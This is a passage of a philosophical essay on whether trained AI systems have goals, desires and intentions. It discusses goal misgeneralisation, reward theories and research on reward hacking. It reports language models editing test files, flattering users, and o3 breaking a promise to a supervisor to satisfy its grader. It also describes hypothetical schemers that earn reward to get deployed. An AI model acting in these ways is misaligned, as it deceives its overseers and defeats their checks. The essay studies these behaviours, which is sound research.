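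If the first system's weights were copied to another computer, the copy, like the mimic, would never have received a reward itself. The chest would explain the copy's behaviour only through the original. If the copy inherits the original's history, as it seems to, why doesn't the mimic? The natural answer relies on what the two machines are like now, since the copy contains the estimates that the rewards shaped, while the mimic may contain only a rule linking pictures of rooms to moves. So history alone doesn't seem to separate them.

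The difference often matters in practice. A system trained only to imitate a skilled player may never have seen the situations that clumsy players get into. After one mistake it may be unable to recover, whereas a system that learned by trial and error has probably made that mistake before.

A mimic can also become an agent. *Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents* describes training a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences of actions, states and rewards. The transformer is trained only to predict, but if software uses its predictions to find the action that leads to the most reward, that action is selected for its consequences. Butlin allows for this route to agency, provided that the system can evaluate the futures it predicts and choose its actions accordingly.

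Systems that no longer learn are less of a problem, since Butlin requires only that the right sort of learning explains their outputs. A system therefore becomes an agent gradually during training and remains one afterwards. Defining agents by their capacity to learn would count an untrained DQN pressing buttons at random as an agent and exclude the same network once its training had ended.

### Language models

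In 2022 Butlin argued that language models with only pre-training are not agents. During pre-training, a model's predictions never affect its next input, because the text already exists. When people use the model to write, each token it produces becomes part of its next input, so choosing tokens for what they make possible later would be useful. But the model has not been trained to do this.

Butlin's later paper on language agents relaxes the criterion. A language agent is a language model with added software that gives it, for example, a memory and ways of acting. According to the summary in *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of lecture slides from Sorbonne Université, the criterion is now whether sensitivity to instrumental value can explain a system's outputs. The system must change itself in response to information about its goals, so that it becomes more likely to achieve them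 over several steps. Changing the weights is one way to do this, but new memories or the text the model is working on might also produce the change.

The paper's verdicts differ from one kind of system to another:

- A chatbot without further training is a borderline case, depending on how systematically it can learn from the text in front of it.
- A chatbot trained on human feedback qualifies, because the training teaches it to choose tokens for what they lead to. But the training scores replies to single prompts, not whole conversations.
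- The characters in Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023, also qualify. Software repeatedly gives a language model each character's biography, goals and relevant memories, and asks what the character should do next. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited others and coordinated the event.
- Reflexion is the clearest case, because its designers built it to evaluate its own attempts and use what it learns.

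Since 2025, companies have increasingly used reinforcement learning to train language models on tasks with many steps. A model may search a program's files, change some code, run the tests, read the error messages and try again, and it is rewarded only if the tests pass at the end. Running the tests isn't itself rewarded, but it gives the model information it needs to fix the program. The reward usually makes all the steps of a successful attempt more likely, so the training resembles Monte Carlo control more than Q-learning. Such a model meets Butlin's original conditions more clearly than a chatbot that people rate one reply at a time.

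Even a model working on its own can produce text for its instrumental value. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, treats reinforcement learning as the basis of agency in artificial systems and gives a puzzle as an example. Julia has two sisters and one brother, Martin. How many sisters does Martin have? The model first writes that there are three girls in total, an intermediate step that makes the right answer easier to reach. Training that rewards only correct answers can reinforce such steps for the same reason that Q-learning reinforces opening the door.

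*Goals Without Authors*, from the AI safety nonprofit LawZero, describes a similar shift. It cites a 2024 paper by Margaret Li and colleagues on how reinforcement learning pushes a model towards acting as a coherent agent but makes it worse at predicting the full range of human text. LawZero also argues that pre-training plants "seeds of implicit agency", because models pick up goals from the people whose writing they learn to predict. On Butlin's account, a model that has only picked up goal-directed behaviour in this way is a mimic. But if reinforcement learning then preserves the behaviour because it helps to earn rewards, the model has its own history of producing that behaviour for its effects.

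These criteria can show that a system has some goal without showing what that goal is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, studied an agent that had to reach a goal in a simple grid, sometimes passing objects that resembled possible goals. An agent may fail such a task because it has the wrong objective, misunderstands the situation or can't work out the right moves, and these failures can produce similar behaviour. The paper concludes that researchers have to examine the agent's internal states as well as its behaviour.

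### The reward theory of desire

A system with goals may still lack desires. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined Radioman, who turns on every radio he comes across. He gets no pleasure from this and can give no reason for it. In *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, Pober (2024) uses this example to argue against the common view that to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about. Radioman has the disposition but doesn't seem to want the radios on.

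Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder propose instead that to desire something for its own sake is to treat it as a reward, in the technical sense of something that triggers a certain kind of learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) traces the idea to Dretske, who held that desires determine which outcomes drive this learning. Arpaly and Schroeder identify human desires with states of the brain's reward system, which compares the reward received with the reward expected and learns from the difference. The temporal-difference error measures much the same difference.

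In *Can machines have desires?*, Tan argues that the theory applies to some machines. Tan first separates reward from pleasure. In one experiment, hospitalised heroin addicts pressed a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes for a dose of morphine so small that they rated it worthless, but they wouldn't do the same for salt water. Tan concludes that the drug was rewarding but not pleasurable. Machines might therefore have rewards without feelings. Tan's candidates are actor-critic systems, in which one part chooses actions and another learns to estimate how well things are going.

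This is more plausible for a machine that is still learning than for a finished one. On Schroeder's version, a system desires something if it is organised so that representing that thing would help to produce a learning signal. A frozen network produces no such signals, so it would lose all its desires when training ended, although on Butlin's account it would still have goals. Also, a separate program often calculates a language model's reward, and the model itself need not represent it. Any desire for the reward might then belong to the model and the training software together.

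Pober revises the theory by identifying desires with what the reward system expects to be rewarding. In Pober's example, Marge expects to hate frog legs, tries them out of politeness and loves them. The original theory seems to imply that she wanted them all along, since she was already organised to find them rewarding. On the revised theory, she comes to want them only once she expects to like them. A frozen DQN still estimates future rewards, so it might keep its desires on this theory. A language model trained only on scores for complete answers need not contain any such estimates, although researchers might find some.

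Many people will think that both theories attribute desires too readily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that learning-based theories are the least initially credible of those it considers, because they allow desires in creatures that by nature can neither move nor feel. Pober admits that one could also modify Radioman so that turning on radios produces the right reward signals and nothing else. DQN is rather like this modified Radioman, with points in place of radios. *Desire homuncularism* argues that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, has a complex model of the game but a goal as "thin" as a thermostat's.

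In later work, Butlin argues that having a desire takes more than having a goal, as Sorbonne Université explains. A desire must play a part in practical reasoning, and it must come from a process that tends to make a creature's desires fit together, for example by weakening desires that keep leading to frustration. The Smallville characters fail the second condition because their designers fixed their goals. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue instead that such agents have desires on nearly every leading theory. They also suggest adding a step in which the model assesses how far each action promoted the agent's overall goals. This might improve the agent's choice of actions, but it wouldn't meet Butlin's second condition unless it could also change the goals.

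A newborn's hunger seems to be a desire that no such process shaped. Butlin can consistently answer that hunger is a basic drive and not a desire, a view stated in the abstract of an earlier paper listed on PhilPeople. Anyone who thinks that hungry babies want milk will probably find Butlin's conditions too strict.

### History or present organisation

Other philosophers think that agency depends on how a system is organised now. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue that language models fail several conditions for autonomous agency. On their account, an agent must produce and maintain itself as an individual through its own activity, as a living cell does, and must generate its own norms. A language model doesn't keep itself in existence by writing text, and engineers choose what it is rewarded for.

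The point about maintenance is correct as a description, but the point about norms is hard to apply consistently. The bird didn't choose to find the pellets tasty either; natural selection gave it that response, and we still say that the bird is after pellets. Barandiaran and Almendros can answer that eating keeps the bird alive, whereas points do nothing for DQN. But, as with functions, this difference bears more on whether success is good for the system than on whether the system has a goal.

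Other accounts based on present organisation are more favourable to machines, though they differ on which ones qualify. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines an agent by its ability to model what would happen if it acted differently. R-Max can do this, but DQN apparently can't, since it estimates how valuable an action is without predicting what will follow. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* uses a looser, "behaviorist" sense of wanting, in which a system wants whatever it keeps steering back towards when it meets obstacles. A mimic that was good enough at recovering from mistakes would want things in this sense.

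Butlin objects that accounts based on reasoning in the moment can't distinguish DQN from AlexNet, because neither does much reasoning before it responds. Defenders of present organisation could instead point out that DQN's outputs depend on estimates of future reward, while AlexNet's don't. Butlin could reply that these numbers are estimates of reward only because of training, and would otherwise be only numbers that happened to lead to certain moves.

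History also helps to identify failures, as it did for Shea's Catcher. If a fault swapped the system's estimates for the door and the coin, the system would take the coin every time, and its history would give us a reason to call this a failure to get the most points. But history isn't enough by itself. If the fault scrambled all the estimates, the system would have the same history but would no longer be pursuing anything.

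## Whether a trained system's goal is the target it was trained on

A system that meets Butlin's conditions for having a goal may have a goal other than its training target. Training kept certain patterns of weights because they raised the reward. Inferring from this that the system pursues reward is like inferring that everything an animal does is an attempt to spread its genes.

### Selected for raising fitness, but seeking food

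Natural selection favoured the frog's snap because it helped frogs leave offspring, but the frog's state isn't about offspring on any of the rival theories. Animals seek food, warmth and mates. Almost none of them can represent how many descendants they will have, and humans, the only species that certainly can, use contraception. Ainslie (2024) suggests that this is because natural selection is slow, so the goals of behaviour have to rest on patterns of reward instead.

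The inference from "it was selected because it raised X" to "it aims at X" conflates claims that need separate defence. Fodor, in *Against Darwinism*, distinguishes a theory of how a behaviour affects fitness, a theory of what the behaviour is for, and a theory of the content of the animal's attitudes. Hearts were selected because pumping blood raised fitness, but their function is to pump blood, not to raise fitness. Nor does having a function imply having an aim, since hearts have a function but no aims.

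Sober distinguishes selection *for* a property from selection *of* the things that have it. In his example, a child's toy sorts balls through holes of different sizes, and only the smallest balls, which are all green, reach the bottom. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small. According to *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, teleosemantic theories require a state to have correlated with the condition it represents, and that condition to have mattered to fitness. Greenness meets the first requirement but not the second, because colour makes no difference to where a ball ends up.

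Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for. They count a system as an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap isn't an optimiser, because although a person searched for a design that would keep water in a bottle, the cap itself doesn't search for anything. Gradient descent searches through possible weights, and it might produce a network that is itself an optimiser. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser and its objective the mesa-objective. No programmer specifies the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective happened to produce good performance in training.

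"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent that learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same score in all of these mazes. If the agent then enters a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, it might go to a door or to a red object.

Hubinger and colleagues also use humans as an example, though they warn that the analogy won't stand up to intense scrutiny. Evolution selected brains for fitness, and those brains make plans, but people don't generally plan to spread their genes, and some decide not to have children. Even if the analogy is loose, this one case is enough to refute the general rule that planners produced by selection aim at what they were selected for. It is a much weaker basis for predictions about machines, because our ancestors had no concept of fitness, whereas a language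 model has been trained on text about rewards and graders before its reinforcement learning begins.

### The coin and the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a network to play it on randomly generated levels. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin, which also ended the level. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. The network learned to reach the coin reliably.

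The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's abilities carried over to the new levels but the intended goal did not.

The number of coins an agent collects can hide the problem, because an agent that runs past coins will bump into many of them. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

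A little variety in where the coin appears during training changes what the agent pursues. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) spread the training coins over the rightmost fifth of the level, and their agent then pursued coins anywhere. Networks of this kind can therefore learn to pursue coins, though the original agent's training did not require it to.

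*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why including a few levels where the coin is not at the end may not always be enough. Suppose that these make up 1 per cent of levels, and that an agent that ignores coins scores zero on them. It still gets 99 per cent of the best possible average score, so training that only approximately maximises the average may produce such an agent. An alternative is to train the agent to minimise its worst regret, where regret is the best possible score on a level minus the agent's score. An agent that ignores coins has the highest possible regret on the levels where the coin is elsewhere, so training that lowers the worst regret can't produce it. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises the average, but not when it approximately minimises the worst expected regret. In experiments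 with simple grid worlds, regret-based methods were also more robust, though they didn't always find the policy required by the theory.

### Four candidates for the goal

The CoinRun agent might be after the reward itself (the 10 points), the outcome its designers wanted (the coin), something that accompanied that outcome in training (the right-hand end of the level), or no single thing. The first three always came together in training, so we can't tell from the agent's behaviour there which it was after.

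The points are the least likely goal. They went to the training software, while the network's input was the picture on the screen. "Whatever earns reward" also resembles "something that promotes fitness", which Shea excludes as the content of the frog's state because it restates success without explaining it. One part of the system, the critic, may well represent reward. The system was an actor-critic system, like Tan's candidates for machine desire, and training adjusted the critic's estimates of future reward to fit the rewards that followed. But the critic only helps to train the actor, which chooses the moves.

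Getting the coin is the best candidate for what training selected for. Touching the coin caused the points and reaching the wall didn't, just as flies' nutrients, not their colour, kept frogs alive. On Shea's theory, and probably on Millikan's, getting the coin is therefore a function of the agent's behaviour, even though the coin and the wall always occurred together. The designers also wanted the agent to get the coin, but the behaviour doesn't have this function because of what they wanted. If a bug had awarded the points for touching the wall, training would have selected for that instead.

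Neander's theory ties content to what a system responds to, so it favours the right-hand end as the content, at least for the states that represent where things are. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

Papineau's ideas can support either the coin or the end of the level as the agent's goal. On his account, a desire is for the result that explains why learning favoured it, which suggests the coin. But a heart performs its specific function even if the lungs fail. By the same reasoning, the agent's steering might have performed its specific function once the agent reached the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there.

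The system may also have no single goal. The critic's estimates were highest just to the left of the final wall. When Langosco and colleagues made this wall permeable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there. So the critic seems to favour being at the wall, while the actor just heads right. This split differs from the indeterminacy that Bergman accepts in simple representations, because two parts of the system each favour something fairly definite.

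Two more of their experiments suggest that causes don't always settle the matter. In one, a mouse in a maze game learned to find a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Presumably the game's software gives the reward when the mouse reaches a certain object, without checking the object's colour or shape. If so, neither property caused the reward more than the other did, and choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designers meant the mouse to collect lines.

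In the other experiment, the agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Keys helped to cause success in training, whereas the wall in CoinRun only accompanied it, so training selected for collecting keys as well as opening chests, roughly as natural selection favours seeking food because food contributes to fitness.

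### Reward as something that shapes habits

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that a trained agent does not, in general, try to maximise reward. Turner thinks textbooks misdescribe what reward does when they present reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a reward signal, as they often do.

Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Just before each press, the robot's network was processing rubbish, bins and arm movements, so the reward strengthens the links between them. No thought about the button preceded the reward, so no such thought gets stronger. If the robot later works out that it could press the button itself, its training has given it no motive to do so. It might even have a motive not to, since rewarding itself for pressing buttons would turn it into a robot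 that no longer puts rubbish away.

Turner responds to the objection that training selects agents for getting a lot of reward by arguing that it selects them just as strongly for anything that reliably accompanies reward, and that evolution selected for fitness without producing animals that pursue fitness. This is right about what behaviour alone can establish, but a causal theory can distinguish the coin from the wall even when the two always occur together.

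Turner's argument is limited to methods that strengthen or weaken an agent's tendencies without planning ahead for reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's reply that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, most clearly for programs such as R-Max that do plan ahead for it.

The more important reply is that a language model differs from Turner's robot, which has no thoughts about reward early in training that could be strengthened. A language model learns what rewards and graders are in pretraining, so it may reason about them from the start of reinforcement learning. If that reasoning leads to higher scores, training will strengthen it. Turner now accepts this but still distinguishes finding an unintended way to do well on a task from wanting the reward signal for its own sake. A model that writes the expected answers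 into its program to pass a test has found an unintended way to do well. To show that it wants reward for its own sake, it would have to reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task unrewarded.

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, describe three kinds of motive, any of which could lead a system to do as well as possible in training. They imagine a coding model that earns reward when its code passes tests and when a second network rates its work highly.

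- A reward-seeker wants the reward, or something closely connected with it.
- A schemer wants something else in the long run, and earns reward because doing well in training will get it deployed, where it can pursue that aim.
- A kludge is a collection of narrower motives, such as passing tests and impressing the rater, which together happen to earn the most reward.

The motive the designers intended can do worse than all of these. If some of the tests are faulty, a model whose only goal is to write correct code will fail them, while models with the other three motives will find a way to pass. So training may select against the designers' goal, rather than just leaving it undetermined.

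Mallen and Shlegeris leave open the possibility that the intended motive survives, because training is never perfect and other things also influence the outcome. A model may never try a trick that would have received more reward. Its pretraining may make some motives more likely, and one general motive may take fewer weights to store than many specific ones. The follow-up post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that the approach leaves out how a system's motives might change as it reflects on them, which could matter most. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* generalises the first kind of motive to include influence after deployment and other closely related aims, which makes "the reward" seem more like a group of similar goals than a single one.

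### Models that learned to game their reward

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. It shows that a system's behaviour doesn't match the designers' goal, but it doesn't show what goal the system has instead.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned a set of small grid games into text and gave them to four language models. Each game has an observed reward, which the player receives, and a hidden one, which measures what the designers wanted. The instructions didn't describe the goal. In a boat race, the player is meant to go round a circuit and gets points for crossing arrow tiles. In one race, GPT-5-mini ended up stepping onto one arrow and back again repeatedly, even after writing in its reasoning that it was going back and forth. Its hidden reward averaged 12.66, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps,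 averaged 48.42.

Qwen also got more of the observed reward than GPT-5-mini, 24.07 against 9.43, which is a reason to doubt that GPT-5-mini wanted points while Qwen wanted to race. If GPT-5-mini was trying to get as many points as it could, it was bad at that too. Some failures of this kind happen because the model doesn't know what the task is. When Çağatan and Zhao told a different Qwen model that the goal was to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96.

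They also trained smaller models directly on the observed reward. This widened the gap between the two rewards, because the models settled on a strategy that produced reward quickly before they had tried the safe one, and reward can only strengthen behaviour that occurs.

Other experiments test whether hacking spreads beyond the task on which a model learned it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that had learned to cheat on a toy task also cheated on two sets of ordinary programming problems, though less often on the harder set. In some models, the score for solving the toy task honestly stopped rising at about the time the cheating began, and in others it fell. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) found that hacking spread even between quite different tasks. Training a model to game code raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling people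 what they want to hear, from 36.2 to 58.7 per cent. Training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2 to 28.3 per cent.

A habit of editing test files wouldn't by itself make a model flatter people, so these models seem to have learned something more general. They may have acquired a motive to satisfy whatever is judging them, or they may now imitate a different sort of character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which included tests of deception, found that reward hacking on coding tasks led to some other misaligned behaviour. Either explanation would fit that result.

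### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested the first possibility more directly. A model whose goal is to satisfy its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, behaves just like one whose goal is to do what its developers intend, as long as both goals call for the same behaviour. The researchers therefore made the goals conflict, somewhat as Langosco and colleagues had done by moving the coin.

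They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leadership preferred another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were the other way round. The documents never described how AI models behaved, so the copies couldn't simply imitate what they had read. The measure is

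$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $R$ is how often a copy uses style $f$, $G$ is what it has read that the grader prefers, and $D$ is what it has read that the developers prefer. A positive number means that the model sides with the grader. To check the method, the researchers applied it to models that they had trained to please the grader, the leadership or users. It identified the right one in nearly every case, although the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

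They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's model o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. As training went on, the model sided increasingly with the grader, while its preferences between the other parties changed much less. They also tried a more serious conflict, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool but could finish its task only by using it. The percentages show how often it broke the promise:

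| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's rate of 87 per cent was close to its rate before it had read any of the documents, so it may already have assumed that finishing the task was what counted. In one case, it noted that the leadership regarded broken promises as failures, wrote "Would grader mark that as a pass?" and then broke its promise. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

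The method also gave higher readings for two models that had learned to hack by editing the test files when Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks. On short programming tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points in the hacking version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 15 points in the hacking version, compared with 2 in the original.

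This is good evidence that beliefs about the grader can guide what a model does, and that training can make those beliefs more influential. It counts against explaining the late o3's behaviour only by narrow habits such as "make the tests pass", because the documents changed its choice between two equally correct ways of writing code. But the rise over time comes from one training run, and the tasks were mostly short. The method also can't distinguish a reward-seeker, which wants the grader's approval for its own sake, from a schemer, which wants it as a means to something else. Neither needs to want the reward signal in Turner's sense.

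Højmark and colleagues mention an Anthropic finding that Claude Fable 5 had an internal representation of its grader. Pushing the model's activity away from this representation changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. If training is to give a state content about the grader, teleosemantic theories require just this kind of state, one that raises reward by carrying information about the grader. But that content would make the state descriptive, like a belief, and not yet a desire to please the grader.

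### Failing at one goal or succeeding at another

When a trained system does something its designers didn't want, we can describe it as failing at the goal it was trained for or as succeeding at a different one. The CoinRun agent might want the coin but wrongly "think" that coins are always on the right, or it might just want to go right. The frog that snaps at a pellet raises the same question. We could attribute the trained goal to almost any system if we were free enough to invent false beliefs for it, so we need to test for those beliefs as well as the goal.

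Both descriptions assume that the system is pursuing something. Langosco and colleagues test this by comparing how probable the system's path would be for an agent pursuing some goal and for a device following a fixed rule. In a small grid world, a path to the place where the goal used to be had a 99.99 per cent chance of coming from an agent. When the starting point moved and the system got stuck, the chance was about 7 per cent. The test can therefore distinguish a misdirected agent from an incompetent one, but not an agent with a false belief from one with a different goal, because both would take the same path.

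To test whether the agent wants the coin but has a false belief about where it is, we can give it information that would correct the belief. If it wants the coin, it should turn aside when a coin comes into view, and stop at the wall rather than run on through it when there is no coin there. The CoinRun agent generally does neither. One could reply that it can't recognise coins, but then saying that it wants the coin no longer helps us predict anything it does.

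In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) recommend the same kind of test for deception. A dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned only that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining when the owner is obviously sceptical, the simpler explanation is more likely. Smith and colleagues propose putting language models in closely related situations, changing what they believe and seeing whether their actions change to match, as the experiment on o3 did.

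A system can behave as its designers want because of a mistake. In one of the grid games that Çağatan and Zhao used, the designers want an agent that doesn't avoid a tile where it may be shut down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well, with a hidden reward of 41.27, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile, labelled "I", for an item to collect. After the shutdown, it concluded that it must have picked the item up. It did what the designers wanted without having the goal they wanted, and it might have acted differently if the tile had been relabelled.

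Both descriptions of the CoinRun agent are partly right, because one fits the function of its behaviour and the other fits its goal. Training kept the behaviour because it led to the coin, so when the agent runs past a coin, the behaviour fails to perform its function. But heading right explains what the agent does in levels it has never seen, so if the agent has a goal at all, heading right is the better candidate, and the agent achieves it. The late o3 is different because its behaviour changed with its beliefs about the grader. When it broke its promise, it seems to have got what it was after, which was not what its developers wanted.

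Tests like these become harder to interpret as models get better at recognising them. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preference in the instructions, some models treated it as a trap. GPT-5.5, for example, took the contrast between the grader and the user to be a test, and wrote its code the way the user wanted. It could have done so out of loyalty to users, or because it correctly guessed what the test's real grader would reward.

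## What would make a trained state an intention

When the late version of o3 broke its promise, it seems to have been seeking its grader's approval, but that doesn't settle whether it intended to break the promise. An intention is a state of being set on doing something, which requires more than pursuing a goal, because a system can pursue a goal without ever deciding on anything.

### What intentions do

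In 1987 the American philosopher Michael Bratman described what sets intentions apart from desires. Suppose that Nora would like to paint her kitchen on Saturday, but would also like to spend the day with her sister, who lives two hours away. She decides to paint. Her intention then has several roles that neither desire had:

- It settles what she will do on Saturday, so she stops comparing the alternatives.
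- It persists. She doesn't reopen the question on Thursday unless something changes, such as her sister falling ill.
- It prompts her to think about means. She needs paint by Friday evening, so she works out when to buy it.
- It rules out incompatible plans. When a friend suggests a long walk on Saturday, she says no, although she would enjoy it.
- It guides what she does until she has finished. If the old colour shows through, she adds another coat, and when the kitchen is done she stops.

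In 1990, Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque adapted Bratman's ideas for artificial agents and defined intention as "choice with commitment". *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) quotes this definition and adds that people can intend what they don't want, as many do when they exercise. They also don't have to intend every side effect they expect. Nora expects the kitchen to smell of paint for days, but if it doesn't, she won't try to make it smell.

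A system can have a goal without this kind of commitment. The game-playing system that learned to go through the door for the chest chooses whichever action has the highest estimate at that moment. Once through the door, it compares its estimates again rather than carrying out an earlier decision to open the chest. If a small error made some other action look slightly better, it would switch at once. Commitment is useful to creatures that can't think everything through again at every step, but a network that can recalculate its estimates in an instant may never need it.

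### Commands and triggers

An intention is a directive state, but many things bring about an outcome without representing it, as a doorstop does when it stops a door. Zina Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, asks what a directive state needs, beyond bringing about an outcome, to represent anything.

Ward argues that to be an intention, a trained state must be able to bring about the same outcome through different behaviour. The heart distributes oxygen, but only by pumping blood, and it would be odd to say that it orders the blood to deliver oxygen. A nerve cell in the spine can also make a muscle contract in only one way. Ward calls such states triggers. By contrast, a state in a monkey's premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, can make the monkey grasp an object with whichever fingers suit the object's shape and the hand's starting position.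 Similarly, someone who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden. These actions have little in common except their outcome, so we explain them by a state that represents that outcome. If a state always led to the same movement, we could explain the movement as a simple effect of the state, and describing what the state represents would add nothing to the explanation.

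The state's contribution must also be specific to the outcome. The parts of the brain that keep us balanced help us throw a ball, but they don't represent throwing, because balance helps with almost everything we do. The state only has to be capable of producing the outcome in different ways, even if it never has. A state that had always produced the same grasp would still qualify if it would have used other fingers after an injury.

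One difficulty is how to count behaviours. A heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute, and if these are different behaviours, the heart passes the test after all. Ward suggests two replies. We could let the purpose of our explanation decide which differences matter, or count two behaviours as different only if the part of the system that uses the state treats them as different. Ward admits that the second reply may be circular, but it is still the better one for anyone interested in original intentionality, because the first makes a state's status depend on what an investigator wants to explain.

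Ward's account concerns what a state can cause now, but Ward notes that a teleosemantic version could require the state to have the function of bringing about the outcome. That version accounts better for failed intentions. Someone can intend to open a safe that nobody could open. No behaviour caused by that intention would succeed, but the state could still have the function of opening the safe, as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping.

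### Intended effects and side effects

Computer scientists have tried to define intention precisely enough to test for it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Francis Rhys Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that an agent's intended outcomes are its reasons for acting as it does. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent if it were also guaranteed to cause that outcome.

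In one of their examples, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the payment is worth 10 to Bob, the garage is worth 4, and he doesn't care about the car, so starting the fire leaves him 6 better off. To find out what he intended, we imagine that he doesn't start the fire but one of its effects happens anyway.

| Effect that happens without Bob's fire | Bob's gain if he does nothing | As good as the 6 from starting the fire? | Intended? |
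|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No | |
| He receives the payment | 10 | Yes | Yes, as his aim |
| The garage burns down, and the insurer pays | 6 | Yes | Yes, as a means |
| Alice's car is destroyed | 0 | No | No |

Bob intends to burn down the garage, even though he would rather keep it, because destroying it gets him the money. He may know that the car will burn, but a guarantee that the car would burn anyway would give him no reason to call off the fire.

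In symbols, the main condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\!\left[U_{Y_{\pi}\mid W}\right]$$

where $\pi$ is what the agent does, $\hat{\pi}$ is something else it could have done, and $U$ is how good the result is for the agent. On the right-hand side, we fix the outcomes $Y$ as they would have been under $\pi$, but only in the circumstances $W$. Both $Y$ and $W$ must be as small as possible. Without this requirement, Alice's car would count as intended, because fixing the payment and the car together also satisfies the condition. But fixing the payment is enough, so the car drops out.

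The definition refers to the agent's own beliefs about causes. In another example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who happens to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian.

Researchers rarely know what a trained network believes or prefers, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the definition. It tests whether the system changes what it does when we fix an outcome in the real environment. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that does as well as possible whichever outcome we fix, and that switches policy only when it gains by doing so.

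By this test, the original CoinRun agent didn't run to the end of the level just to get the coin, since it kept going when the coin was right in front of it. In another experiment, GPT-4 was instructed to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped when the user mentioned a banana, and kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple. When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey". *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses the same definition to build benchmarks that test whether language models consistently intend helpful and harmless outcomes.

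The definition doesn't depend on how the agent came to have its beliefs and preferences. A chance copy of GPT-4 would respond to each change as GPT-4 does, and so would pass or fail the same tests. History may still matter to intention, because the version of the definition that refers to beliefs presupposes that the agent has states about garages and insurance, and on a teleosemantic theory those states get their content from a history.

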